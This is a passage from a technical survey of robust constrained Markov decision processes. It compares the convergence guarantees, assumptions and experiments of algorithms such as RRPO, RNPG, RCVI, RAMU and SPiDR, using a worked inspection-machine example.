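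Under either condition, descent comes within ε of the optimum after a number of updates proportional to ε⁻⁴, the same rate as in the withdrawn result. For an ordinary MDP, ε⁻¹ is enough, and nobody knows whether the slower rate is unavoidable. The bound also grows with the eighteenth power of the effective horizon, which is a factor of 10³⁶ at γ = 0.99. The result therefore shows that descent does not get stuck, but it gives almost no information about running time.

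An RCMDP often satisfies neither condition, because reward and cost have different worst models and tie at the optimum. The inspection machine satisfies neither, yet descent on the larger shortfall still finds x = 0.421, so the conditions are not necessary.

They also leave open the case of s-rectangular sets with a single cost. Dynamic programming solves these problems efficiently, but gradient descent has not been proven to always reach the optimum. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does, and give a two-state example in which dominance holds even though both conditions fail. Li sketches a possible proof for convex sets. It would shrink the set slightly so that the worst model is unique, then let the shrinkage go to zero.

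### Hard in the worst case, and in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and typical ones may be much easier. Programs routinely solve 3-SAT formulas that come from real engineering problems and have many thousands of clauses. Similarly, there is no particular reason to expect an RCMDP that describes a robot to resemble the ones in these proofs.

The experiments in Kitamura and colleagues' 2024 paper give some evidence on easier cases. They used small random problems with five cost limits each, set so that a feasible policy existed. One group had seven states, four actions and a list of five models, and another had five states, three actions and a KL set. In both groups, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met the limits at a low objective cost, on average over ten random seeds. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the KL set, and a version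 that averaged its policies failed with the list of models. In ordinary CMDPs, where linear programming gives the true optimum, the epigraph method came close to it. The robust problems had no such benchmark, so it is unknown how much better a policy could have done.

A policy at a poor local minimum earns less reward than the best feasible policy, but the safety guarantee still holds if its worst-case cost is within the limit. A search that finds no feasible policy is harder to interpret, because the limits may be impossible to meet or the search may have stopped at an infeasible local minimum. Restarting from other policies may find a feasible one, but repeated failures don't prove that none exists.

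## Algorithms with proved guarantees, and what the guarantees say

The hardness results do not rule out useful RCMDP algorithms, but they limit what anyone can prove about them. Since 2022, researchers have published several methods with convergence proofs. The usual summary is that each method finds a near-optimal policy that meets the limit within a given number of iterations. However, the proofs differ in which policies they compare the returned policy's reward with, how much violation they permit and what they assume. Some of the assumptions fail even on the inspection machine.

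### A primal-dual method from 2022

Wang and colleagues' 2022 primal-dual method alternately updates the policy and the multiplier λ, using worst-case rewards and costs. If some policy has slack ζ, the method caps the multiplier at 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), which the optimal multiplier never exceeds. For the inspection machine with p between 0.25 and 0.75, the cap is about 33 and the optimal multiplier is 27/11.

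After a number of iterations proportional to ε⁻⁴, the algorithm reaches a point where the policy and the multiplier have both almost stopped changing. This gives no guarantee about the reward, because such a stationary point can be far from the best policy. The constraint violation is at most 2ε if the multiplier is still below its cap at that point, because a larger violation would still be pushing the multiplier up. If the multiplier has reached the cap, the violation has no guaranteed bound. A higher cap is less likely to be reached but increases the number of iterations.

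The theorem also requires gradients that vary smoothly with the policy. With contamination sets the gradients do not, because a small change of policy can switch the worst next state, so Wang and colleagues replace the minimum over next states with a smooth approximation. In the 2022 paper, they aimed only to solve the dual problem. They warned that strong duality might fail and gave an example in which the worst-case occupancy measures do not form a convex set. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as assuming strong duality.

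### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues avoid the multiplier altogether. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), improves one quantity at a time:

1. Compute the worst-case reward and every worst-case cost of the current policy.
2. If some cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance δ, update the policy to reduce that cost.
3. Otherwise, update the policy to increase the worst-case reward. If the current policy has the best reward so far, record it and raise the reward threshold to match.

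At the end, the algorithm returns the recorded policy. (In the published pseudocode, raising the threshold does not change the policy, so a literal implementation would stop at the first acceptable policy it found. The convergence proof assumes an update in every iteration, so step 3 includes one here.)

The update is a natural policy gradient step. Let Q(s, a) be the worst-case discounted total of the chosen quantity after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The new policy is

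π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( η Q(s, a)/(1 − γ) ),

with a minus sign in the exponent if the quantity is a cost. The step size η controls how far each update goes.

Suppose the inspection machine starts with x = 0.1. Its worst-case visits are 0.025, well below the floor of 0.1, so the first update increases visits. In the worst model for visits, p = 0.75, attempting an inspection leads to 0.136 expected discounted visits and not attempting one leads to 0.012. With η = 1, the update multiplies the odds of an attempt by exp(0.1235/0.5), or 1.28, and x rises to 0.125. Further updates raise x until the visits are within δ of the floor. Reward updates then lower x again, and the policy moves back and forth near the boundary.

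The tolerance affects which policy the algorithm returns. With δ = 0.01, any x of at least 0.377 is acceptable. At x = 0.377 the machine is a tenth short on visits, so the guaranteed reward is 1.752, more than the 1.727 of the best stationary policy that fully meets the floor.

RRPO adapts CRPO, an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs that Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published in 2021. CRPO returns one of its acceptable policies at random, while RRPO returns the best one it recorded. On a simulated running robot, Ma and colleagues found that this change greatly reduced the variance of the reward compared with a robust version of CRPO.

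### An error that more computation cannot remove

The RRPO theorem assumes that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that every policy has some minimum chance of visiting every state in its worst model. Let c be the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between any two of its models for the same state and action. The tolerance δ has to exceed

(terms that shrink with more computation) + 4ℓc/(1 − γ)²,

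where ℓ measures how strongly the share of time spent in each state responds to a change in the transition model. The policy that RRPO returns then breaks each limit by at most δ, and its expected worst-case reward falls short of the optimum by no more than the expression above. The shrinking terms fall below ε after about ε⁻² iterations. The last term stays the same however long the algorithm runs.

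The residual term arises because the proof measures progress by the distance between the current policy and the best one. In an ordinary CMDP, each update reduces this distance by an amount that grows with the shortfall in the quantity being improved, so large shortfalls can't persist. In an RCMDP, the algorithm computes the update in the worst model for the current policy, but the best policy may have a different worst model, in which it visits different states. This discrepancy can be proportional to c. Once the shortfall is below that level, the proof no longer guarantees that updates bring the policy closer to the best one.

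The first version of the paper left this term out. Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, revealed a mistake in one inequality.

The residual greatly weakens the guarantee. For the inspection machine, c is 0.5 and ℓ is about 0.4, so the permitted shortfall in visits is at least 3.2. A machine that is never inspected falls short by only 0.1, so every policy satisfies the theorem's bound. Raising the floor in advance would not compensate for this, because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a visit. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, the residual is 40,000c, which exceeds the largest possible total cost of 100 unless c is below 0.0025.

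Training on the nominal model alone has a similar guarantee. For any fixed policy, replacing P0 with another model in U changes the expected cost or reward by at most ℓc/(1 − γ). A policy that solves the ordinary CMDP in P0 therefore breaks the limit by at most this much in any model in U. Its worst-case reward is also within ℓc/(1 − γ) of the robust optimum, because the robust optimal policy also meets the limit in P0 and so cannot earn more reward there than the nominal policy. This residual is smaller than RRPO's by a factor of 4/(1 − γ), which is 8 for the inspection machine and 400 at γ = 0.99. Ma and colleagues remark that an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs should have a bound with the same kind of constant. Their theorem is therefore no reason to prefer robust training to nominal training, and RRPO has to be justified by how it performs.

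The algorithm may perform far better than its bound. On the inspection machine, for example, all policies share the same worst models, so the discrepancy that produces the residual is zero. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can have a guarantee without the residual for every RCMDP, because finding a nearly feasible stationary policy is NP-hard when there are many constraints.

### The gridworld and the mountain car

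Ma and colleagues' slippery-floor experiment uses a 4-by-6 grid with a short route to the target that passes close to obstacles and a long route that stays clear of them. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid incurs a cost of 1, and the expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2. The short route incurs no cost without slips, but in the test each move has a 0.2 probability of slipping. After a million training steps, RRPO had learned the long route, while ordinary CRPO had learned the short one.

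In the second test, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Each step with a speed above 0.06 incurs a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost may not exceed 4. Both algorithms learned policies that met this limit under normal gravity. When Ma and colleagues raised the gravity parameter from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO's policy incurred much less cost than CRPO's.

The robust guarantee does not cover this improvement, because the test model was far outside the uncertainty set. The set for the car had a Euclidean radius of 0.0002, which Ma and colleagues chose by hand from five candidates. Larger values made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust policy. But the car's motion is deterministic, so stronger gravity moves all the probability from one next state to another, a Euclidean distance of about 1.4. Training against small random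 disturbances seems to have made the car slower in general, which also helped under stronger gravity. The results are encouraging, but each experiment used only three random seeds.

### The robust natural policy gradient

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, present a method with a stronger guarantee, a near-optimal policy with no violation at all. Their robust natural policy gradient (RNPG) solves a relative of the epigraph problem. As before, let f(π) be the worst-case objective cost and h(π) the largest amount by which a worst-case cost exceeds its limit. RNPG minimises

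max{ f(π)/λ, h(π) + ξ }

for a fixed large λ and a safety margin ξ. When the policy breaks a limit by much, the second term is larger and the updates reduce the violation. Otherwise they reduce the objective cost. The epigraph method has to repeat its search for each new target y, whereas RNPG needs only one search.

Each iteration identifies the larger term, evaluates it in its worst model, multiplies every π(a | s) by exp(−αQ(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is a form of mirror descent that minimises a linear approximation of the larger term plus a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, which limits how much each update changes the policy. Ganguly and colleagues also tested a version with a squared-distance penalty, which did worse.

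Without the margin, the exact solution to this problem usually breaks the limit. For the inspection machine, f is the largest expected number of visits, since each visit reduces the reward by one unit. With λ = 50 and ξ = 0, the two terms balance at x = 0.398, where worst-case visits are 0.095 instead of the required 0.1. The violation is at most 1/(λ(1 − γ)), so a larger λ reduces it, and adding a margin removes it. With ξ = 0.05, the theorem's choice of λ is 80 and the solution is x = 0.627. This gives 0.145 worst-case visits, but the guaranteed reward drops from 1.727 to 1.620.

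The theorem states that RNPG finds a policy that meets every limit and comes within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to

|S| log|A| / ( ε² ξ² (1 − γ)² (1 − β)² ),

where β comes from one of its assumptions. (The power of 1 − γ is doubtful. Substituting λ into the lemma behind the theorem gives the sixth power instead of the second.) If ξ is unknown, setting it to zero and λ to 2/(ε(1 − γ)) gives a policy within ε of the optimum that breaks the limits by at most ε, after about ε⁻⁴ iterations.

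### What the RNPG theorem assumes

The zero-violation result requires the optimal policy to have slack of at least ξ. But the optimum normally has no slack when the limits affect which policy is best, as on the inspection machine. The proof also works if we replace the optimum with the best policy that has slack ξ. On this reading, RNPG achieves zero violation by tightening the limit, and the reward lost by doing so is in addition to ε.

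A second assumption is that γP(s' | s, a) ≤ βP0(s' | s, a) for some β below 1, for every model P in U and every transition. No transition can then be more than 1/γ times as likely as in the nominal model P0. This is much stricter than the explanation Ganguly and colleagues give, which is that no model in U may allow transitions that are impossible in P0. At γ = 0.5, a transition's probability can double, which is enough for the inspection machine. At γ = 0.99, an attempt that fails half the time in the nominal model can fail at most 50.5 per cent of the time in any other. The assumption therefore allows only tiny uncertainty sets when the horizon is long. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce it in their experiments, and report that the algorithm still performed well.

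The third assumption is that one policy minimises the maximum from every starting state. Constrained problems often have no such policy, because the best one depends on where the system starts. For λ = 50 and ξ = 0, the minimiser for the inspection machine is x = 0.398 if it starts in s0, but x = 0 if it starts in s1, because it has then already made a visit that exceeds the floor.

These assumptions became more important in 2026, when minimising the largest of several worst-case costs to within a small error was proved NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. RNPG's objective is such a maximum, so unless P = NP, its rate cannot hold for every RCMDP and the assumptions must exclude the hard cases. An engineer would need to check the assumptions before relying on the guarantee, but checking the third is about as hard as solving the original problem.

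### How fast RNPG ran

Ganguly and colleagues timed RNPG against the epigraph method on four small problems. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Problem | RNPG | Epigraph, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 49 | 191 | 290 |
| Random MDP (Garnet) | 78 | 290 | 453 |
| Frozen lake | 160 | 454 | 620 |
| Garbage collection | 177 | 345 | 490 |

RNPG was about two to four times as fast as the epigraph method at γ = 0.9 and about three to six times as fast at γ = 0.995. The epigraph method was timed over a fixed schedule of 10 bisection steps with 100 policy updates each, so these comparisons do not show how long each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

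RNPG was the only method tested that found a policy within the cost limit in the river-swimming problem, where a swimmer in a chain of six islands earns rewards at the two ends but faces more danger downstream. On the random problem, with 15 states and 20 actions, it met the limit and earned more reward than the epigraph method. It used λ = 50 throughout and no margin. With these settings, the exact minimiser tends to exceed the limit slightly, so RNPG's policies met the limit because of where the algorithm stopped, and the zero-violation theorem does not cover them.

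### Robust constrained value iteration

The RRPO and RNPG theorems bound the number of iterations and assume that a subroutine supplies accurate worst-case values. For common uncertainty sets, each evaluation takes about ε⁻² samples from the nominal model, so ε⁻² iterations take about ε⁻⁴ samples. Ganguly and Ghosh bound the number of samples directly and need only about ε⁻². Their robust constrained value iteration (RCVI) handles episodes of H steps with one constraint, and its policies can treat the remaining budget as part of the state. It requires a generative model, a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action.

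RCVI works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it draws N next states, estimates the nominal distribution from them and places a ball of radius ρ around the estimate. It then calculates each action's worst-case future reward and worst-case final slack for every possible remaining budget. Finally, it chooses the action probabilities that maximise reward while keeping the average slack at or above −ε/2.

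Suppose one action has a worst-case reward of 1 and a slack of 0.3, while another has a reward of 4 and a slack of −0.6. Ignoring the small allowance of ε/2, RCVI takes the second action with probability 1/3, which gives an average slack of 0 and an average reward of 2. RCVI never needs to mix more than two actions. If no mixture meets the requirement, it takes the action with the most slack.

The allowances do not add up over the episode, because each check concerns the final total and not the cost of a single step. The check at the first step therefore protects the whole episode, apart from sampling error. For total variation sets, a total number of samples of order

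|S| |A| H⁵/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, keeps the violation to at most ε with high probability. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this expression is 128 million, before the constant and the logarithm. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32. Tracking the budget adds almost nothing to the number of samples, because the costs are known and the same samples serve every budget, but it does increase the computing time.

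The other sets need more data. For a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, the bound has an extra factor of about 500. For a KL ball, the extra factor is 1/(ρ²ζ²), where ζ is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. With ρ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, this factor is one million.

The reward guarantee is weaker than the bound on violation, because RCVI's reward is guaranteed to be within ε only of that of the best policy that meets the limit on every path. The theorem also assumes that such a policy exists, and this assumption can easily fail for total variation sets.

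Designers can rule out violations if they know which next states are possible. RCVI can then be restricted to actions that leave the limit achievable whichever of those states comes next. The limit holds on every path and the reward guarantee is unchanged, though this version may earn less reward in practice.

### Learning against an active adversary

The methods so far learn in a nominal model and guard against others near it. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, need no nominal model. They represent the source of uncertainty as an opponent with its own actions, such as the other drivers when a car merges into a busy lane. The next state is

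s' = f(s, a, ā) + noise,

where ā is the opponent's action and f is an unknown function that the algorithm learns from experience.

Before each episode, the RHC-UCRL algorithm has a range of models that fit its data. It picks a policy for the agent using the most favourable of these models, which encourages exploration, and a policy for the opponent using the least favourable. It scores both policies by the reward minus λ times any constraint violation. The agent and opponent then play an episode using these policies, and the new data narrow the range of models.

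The theorem bounds two totals over T episodes. The regret is the total difference between the best policy's worst-case reward and the worst-case reward of the policies used. The total violation includes only episodes that break the limit, so episodes within the limit cannot offset them. Under conditions on how quickly the model can be learned, both totals grow more slowly than T, so the average violation per episode approaches zero, although early episodes may still break the limit badly.

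The violation is measured against the opponent that the algorithm played, which may not be the one that causes the largest violation. An opponent may lower the reward instead if that reduces the combined score more. A large λ limits this problem, because an opponent that ignores a possible violation of size v misses a λv reduction in the score, while lowering the reward can reduce the score by only about H. The theorem lets λ grow with T, so the gap between the measured and worst-case violations should eventually disappear, but a larger λ increases the regret bound.

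The bounds contain a factor C^H, where C depends on how sensitive the dynamics and the policies are to small changes. If the dynamics preserve the distance between nearby states, C is at least 2, so the factor is at least a million for 20 steps and more than 10¹⁵⁰ for the 500-step pole-balancing task in the experiments. The theorem establishes what happens in the limit of very many episodes, but its bound is too large to be useful for any realistic number of them.

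In those experiments, RHC-UCRL kept costs below the limit of 30 when balancing a pole on a cart, and its reward approached the maximum of about 500 after 4,000 episodes. It also stayed within the limit on a pendulum task. The only baseline, an earlier method that ignores the limit, exceeded it in both tasks. A comparison with a constrained but non-robust method would have shown how much modelling the opponent contributed.

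The algorithm also has to control the opponent during training. This is possible in a simulator or on a test track with hired drivers, but not on a public road.

### The guarantees compared

In the table, "vanishing" means that the permitted violation can be made as small as desired with enough computation or data, and "residual" means that part of it remains.

| Method | Setting | Main assumptions | Guarantee on reward | Guarantee on the limit | Violation |
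|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual method (2022) | Discounted, parameterised policies | Some policy has slack; smooth gradients | None beyond reaching a stationary point | Within 2ε if the multiplier stays below its cap | Vanishing, if the condition holds |
| RRPO | Discounted, stationary policies | Every policy visits every state in its worst model | Within ε + 4ℓc/(1 − γ)² of the optimum | Within a tolerance that includes the same residual | Residual |
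| RNPG, known margin ξ | Discounted, stationary policies | Optimum has slack ξ; transitions less than 1/γ times as likely as in P0; one policy best from every start | Within ε of the optimum | Met | Zero |
| RNPG, no margin | Discounted, stationary policies | As above, but no slack needed | Within ε of the optimum | Within ε | Vanishing |
| RCVI | Episodic, one limit, generative model, policies that track the budget | Some policy meets the limit on every path | Within ε of the best such policy | Within ε on average | Vanishing |
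| RCVI, safe actions only | As for RCVI | As for RCVI, with possible next states known | As for RCVI | Met on every path | Zero |
| RHC-UCRL | Episodic, learning while playing an opponent | Smooth dynamics and policies; reliable estimates of model error | Average regret approaches zero | Average violation against the opponent played approaches zero | Vanishing |

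## Methods for large problems: adversaries, risk measures and penalised costs

The algorithms with proven guarantees need a policy's worst-case value, which a program can compute if it can visit every state. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10²⁴ states. For problems of this size, researchers train neural networks to estimate future reward and cost from examples. They also have to replace the exact search for the worst transition model with a method that needs less computation, and the algorithms differ mainly in which replacement they use.

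### Approximate worst cases

Russel and colleagues proposed the RCMDP in 2020, along with a learning algorithm for it. The algorithm simulates the current policy. At each step, it uses estimates of future cost to pick the worst next-state distribution in a ball around the nominal one, and draws the next state from it. It then adjusts the policy and, more slowly, the Lagrange multiplier.

Errors in the estimates can lead the algorithm to the wrong distribution. It also uses a single worst-case model for both reward and cost, which is unsafe on the inspection machine unless the constraint has priority. Standard theory guarantees convergence only to a local saddle point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier bring no gain. The algorithm was tested only on an inventory problem with a finite number of stock levels. Russel and colleagues reported the returns but not the constraint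 costs, so the test does not show whether the policy stayed within the cost limit.

Mankowitz and colleagues used neural networks and a short list of models. Their agent acts only in the nominal simulator. After each action, the program also computes the next state in three perturbed simulators, for example ones with a longer or heavier pole. The critic, a network that estimates future reward or cost, then learns from the worst of these next states, so if their estimated future costs are 2, 3 and 6, it learns from the state with a cost of 6.

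This method can be too lenient, because the real system may be worse than all three simulators. It can also be too strict, because the worst simulator may change from one step to the next, as if the pole changed length mid-swing. Since the agent never completes a run in a perturbed simulator, its cost estimates may also be poor in states that only such runs would reach.

Average costs under unseen perturbations stayed well above the limits, but on a walking task with altered thigh lengths they fell far below the limit, which suggests unnecessary caution. Average return in the perturbed tests was higher with robust training, rising from 673 to 734 out of a possible 1,000 with one base algorithm and from 599 to 752 with the other.

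A third approach trains an adversary. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which represents the worst model by a formula with adjustable parameters. For continuous states, this can be a mixture of bell curves over next states. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the current policy's reward as low as possible, and a second search finds the worst model for the constraint. RCPO then updates the policy to increase its worst-case reward, keeping it within a KL divergence δ of the previous version. Finally, it moves the policy to the nearest one that appears to satisfy the constraint.

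The adversary can miss the worst model if its formula cannot express that model or if gradient descent stops too early. The theorem for RCPO therefore assumes that the search comes within ε of the true worst-case values. It bounds how much the worst-case reward can fall and how far the cost can exceed its limit after one update, but it does not guarantee that the reward rises. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, four actions and costs of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a total cost above 100, yet the permitted violation is at least six million times √(δ/2). To bring it below 1, δ would have to be less than 10⁻¹³.

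Sun and colleagues describe the two methods from 2020 as heuristic because their policy updates treat the worst model as fixed, although it changes with the policy. This matters less for small steps, because Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of a worst-case value equals the ordinary gradient in the worst model if that model is unique. The update can still go wrong if several models are equally bad, if the step is large enough to change the worst model, or if the algorithm has misidentified the worst model.

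RCPO was the only method to meet the limit in two of three small test problems, where Mankowitz and colleagues' method broke it, and all the methods met the limit in the third. The one test with neural networks, in which a simulated robot gathers objects, compared RCPO only with non-robust methods, so it does not show whether a trained adversary is better than a short list of simulators in a large problem. In that test, RCPO met the limit under added noise and earned much more reward than the other methods.

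### Domain randomisation with a cost limit

Most roboticists avoid worst cases altogether and use domain randomisation. They describe the simulator's uncertain properties, such as friction and motor strength, by parameters ξ, choose a distribution μ over them, and train on many sampled simulators P_ξ at once. Adding a cost limit gives the problem

maximise E_ξ[ J_r(π, P_ξ) ] over policies π, subject to E_ξ[ J_c(π, P_ξ) ] ≤ b.

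This method needs no adversary and suits modern simulators, which can run thousands of copies in parallel. But the limit applies to the average cost over models, so a low cost in one model can offset a high cost in another.

Suppose the inspection machine's failure probability p is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability. The policy must average 0.1 discounted visits across the two models. The visits are 6x/(8 + 3x) in the first model and 2x/(8 + x) in the second, and their average is 0.1 when x = 0.213.

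| Policy | Visits at p = 0.25 | Visits at p = 0.75 | Average visits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, x = 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 1.900 |
| Robust, x = 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.100 | 0.186 | 1.814 |

If the real machine has p = 0.75, the first policy makes only about half the required visits. It is almost the same as the policy trained at p = 0.5 alone (x = 0.2105), so training on both models added almost no protection.

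Rare models can exceed the limit by much more. When costs cannot be negative, a model with probability w can have a cost as high as b/w while the average cost stays within the limit b. A simulator that makes up 1 per cent of the training distribution could therefore have a cost 100 times the limit.

As with mixed policies, meeting the limit on average may be enough for a large fleet if its robots vary in the same way as the simulators, but it does not ensure that an individual robot is safe.

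A policy with memory can do better than a stationary one because it can learn during a run which model applies. After many failed attempts, for example, an inspection controller could infer that p is high and try more often. Most of the methods here still use stationary policies for simplicity.

### A risk measure at every step

Between the average and the worst case lies a family of compromises, which give more weight to bad models without considering only the worst. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea, known as RAMU. It starts from a distribution μ(s, a) over possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and replaces the average over models by a risk measure ρ. If V is the future cost from the next state, the backup for costs is

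Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ( Σ_s' p(s') V(s') ), with p drawn from μ(s, a).

A risk measure turns a set of possible costs and their probabilities into a single number. RAMU requires a coherent one, which has four properties:

- Raising some of the costs never lowers the risk.
- Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Blending two uncertain costs never gives a higher risk than the same blend of their separate risks.

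The mean, the worst case and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are all coherent risk measures. CVaR is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases.

Suppose an action has an immediate cost of 1 and γ = 0.9. Five equally likely models predict expected future costs of 7, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 3, which gives a backup of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. CVaR over the worst 40 per cent averages the two highest costs, 7 and 3, and gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Queeney and Benosman's experiments used another coherent risk measure, the Wang transform, which gives every model some weight but gives more to those that predict higher costs.

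| Risk measure | Weights on 7, 3, 2, 2, 1 | Future cost | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.70 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 | 4.49 | 5.04 |
| CVaR, worst 40 per cent | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Worst case | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7.00 | 7.30 |

The program only has to sort the models by cost and apply fixed weights, so it needs no adversary.

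### Ambiguity sets

The weights also connect RAMU to robust optimisation. The CVaR row shows the weights an adversary would choose if it could redistribute probability among the five models but give no model more than 0.5, which is 2.5 times its original share. Every coherent risk measure similarly equals the highest average cost over some set of reweightings.

Queeney and Benosman apply this fact at every step. They prove that RAMU's cost constraint is the same as

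maximum over β in B of E_{P∼β}[ J_c(π, P) ] ≤ b,

where each β is a distribution over transition models. The ambiguity set B contains all the reweightings of μ that the risk measure allows, chosen separately for each state and action. The worst-case reward has a similar form, with its own ambiguity set. Because each member of B is a distribution over models, the constraint limits average costs under reweighted distributions. It does not limit the cost in every model that μ considers possible.

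To see the difference in the inspection machine example, suppose p is uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and the engineers apply CVaR to the worst quarter of models. For visits, the worst quarter runs from p = 0.625 to p = 0.75 and averages 0.6875. The backup is linear in p, so RAMU gives the same policy, x = 0.337, as training at p = 0.6875 throughout. That policy meets the floor for 87.5 per cent of the possible values of p, but makes only 0.081 visits at p = 0.75.

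The proof shows that, in general, averaging the models under each allowed reweighting produces an ordinary rectangular uncertainty set, and that RAMU solves the RCMDP for that set. In this example the set contains values of p from 0.3125 to 0.6875. A real machine meets the floor if its p stays in this range, even if p changes during the run, but may not if p is outside the range, even if μ gave that value positive probability density.

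RAMU applies a risk measure across possible models but averages over outcomes within each model. Suppose one action is known to have a 10 per cent chance of causing damage, at a cost of 10. For a second action, there is a 10 per cent chance that the true model is one in which it always causes this damage, and otherwise it never does. Both actions have an expected cost of 1. With CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of models, RAMU assigns a cost of 1 to the first action, because its expected cost is the same in every model, and 10 to the second. Applying the same risk measure to outcomes would assign 10 to both.

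This choice suits a limit on expected cost. Someone who wants to prevent rare disasters even in a known model needs a different constraint.

### Perturbed control tasks

RAMU does not need a randomised simulator. In the experiments, it took each movement observed in a single training environment and generated five altered versions, stretching or shrinking the change in each coordinate by up to 20 per cent. The method can therefore train on data from a real machine, where an adversary's interventions might be dangerous.

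Queeney and Benosman tested it on five simulated tasks involving a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost limit of 100 units. They trained five policies per task and varied one physical property in the tests, such as the pole's length, which ranged from 25 per cent below normal to 25 per cent above. The table gives the share of policies that met the limit across all tasks and test environments, with average reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training.

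| Method | Met the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, mean over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The adversary was a second policy that took control for 5 per cent of the training steps and acted to raise the cost. Training with this adversary gave slightly better safety than RAMU and slightly worse reward.

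Most of RAMU's improvement came from the altered movements. Taking a plain average over them raised the share from 51 to 74 per cent, and the risk measure added another six percentage points. Averaging over altered movements amounts to training on a noisier system, which may itself encourage caution.

Domain randomisation worked well only when training varied the same property as the tests. When training covered half the test range of that property, it earned the highest reward. When training varied the pole's mass but the tests varied its length, or there was a similar mismatch on the other robots, it was hardly safer than ordinary training. RAMU did not require designers to know which property would change, but one in five of its policies still broke the limit.

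### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Adding a penalty to the cost of actions whose results are uncertain could make domain randomisation safer. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this and leaves the rest of the training process unchanged.

The method rests on an upper bound on the real cost. Let D_ξ(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of simulator ξ and the real system. Let L be the largest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state, so that two states a distance d apart differ in future cost by at most Ld. Then

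J_c(π, P*) ≤ E_ξ[ E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + γ L D_ξ(s_t, a_t) ) ] ],

where the inner expectation is over runs of the policy in simulator ξ.

The proof follows the proof of the simulation lemma, except that replacing one simulated transition with a real one changes the future cost by at most L D_ξ. The gap between simulated and real cost is therefore small for a policy that rarely takes actions whose results the simulators model inaccurately.

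The ideal penalty for a state and action would be γL times the largest D_ξ over the simulators. (The published formula divides this by 1 − γ, which makes the penalty larger than the proof needs but still safe.) Any policy that keeps the average penalised cost within b would then also keep the real cost within b. But nobody can compute this penalty, because it depends on the unknown P*.

SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. From the same state and action, it samples one next state from each of n simulators, computes the variance of each state coordinate across the samples, and adds these variances to get v(s, a). For example, if four simulators predict that a car driving straight will be 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00 metres ahead, the variance is 0.00005. If they predict sideways positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 metres in a fast turn, the variance is 0.05. With a penalty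 weight λ of 10, the turn adds 0.5 to the cost, while driving straight adds 0.0005.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a batch of simulators, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, compute what an ensemble of n other sampled simulators would do from the same state and action, and calculate v.
3. Record the cost as c + λv.
4. Pass the runs to any algorithm for ordinary CMDPs, and repeat.

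On three tasks, As and colleagues found that an ensemble of eight was enough to keep costs within the limit, and that ensembles of up to 32 added little training time. They combined SPiDR with three different CMDP algorithms, including CRPO, without redesigning any of them.

### What the SPiDR guarantee assumes

The main safety theorem covers the ideal penalty and assumes that some policy satisfies the penalised constraint, that every D_ξ is finite and that a finite L exists. The last assumption fails in many practical problems. On the walking robot in the experiments, for example, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold, so two almost identical states can have different costs.

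A second theorem connects the ideal penalty to the variance. With high probability, the largest D_ξ is at most a multiple of v, plus a term proportional to ε and terms that shrink as the ensemble grows. Here ε measures how far the real system and each simulator lie from the average of all the simulators, in KL divergence, and adding simulators does not remove the ε term. The theorem also requires a bounded state space and a minimum spread in the predictions for every state and action. Because of this minimum spread, a large enough λ makes λv cover the other terms too, but the right λ depends on quantities that engineers do not know.

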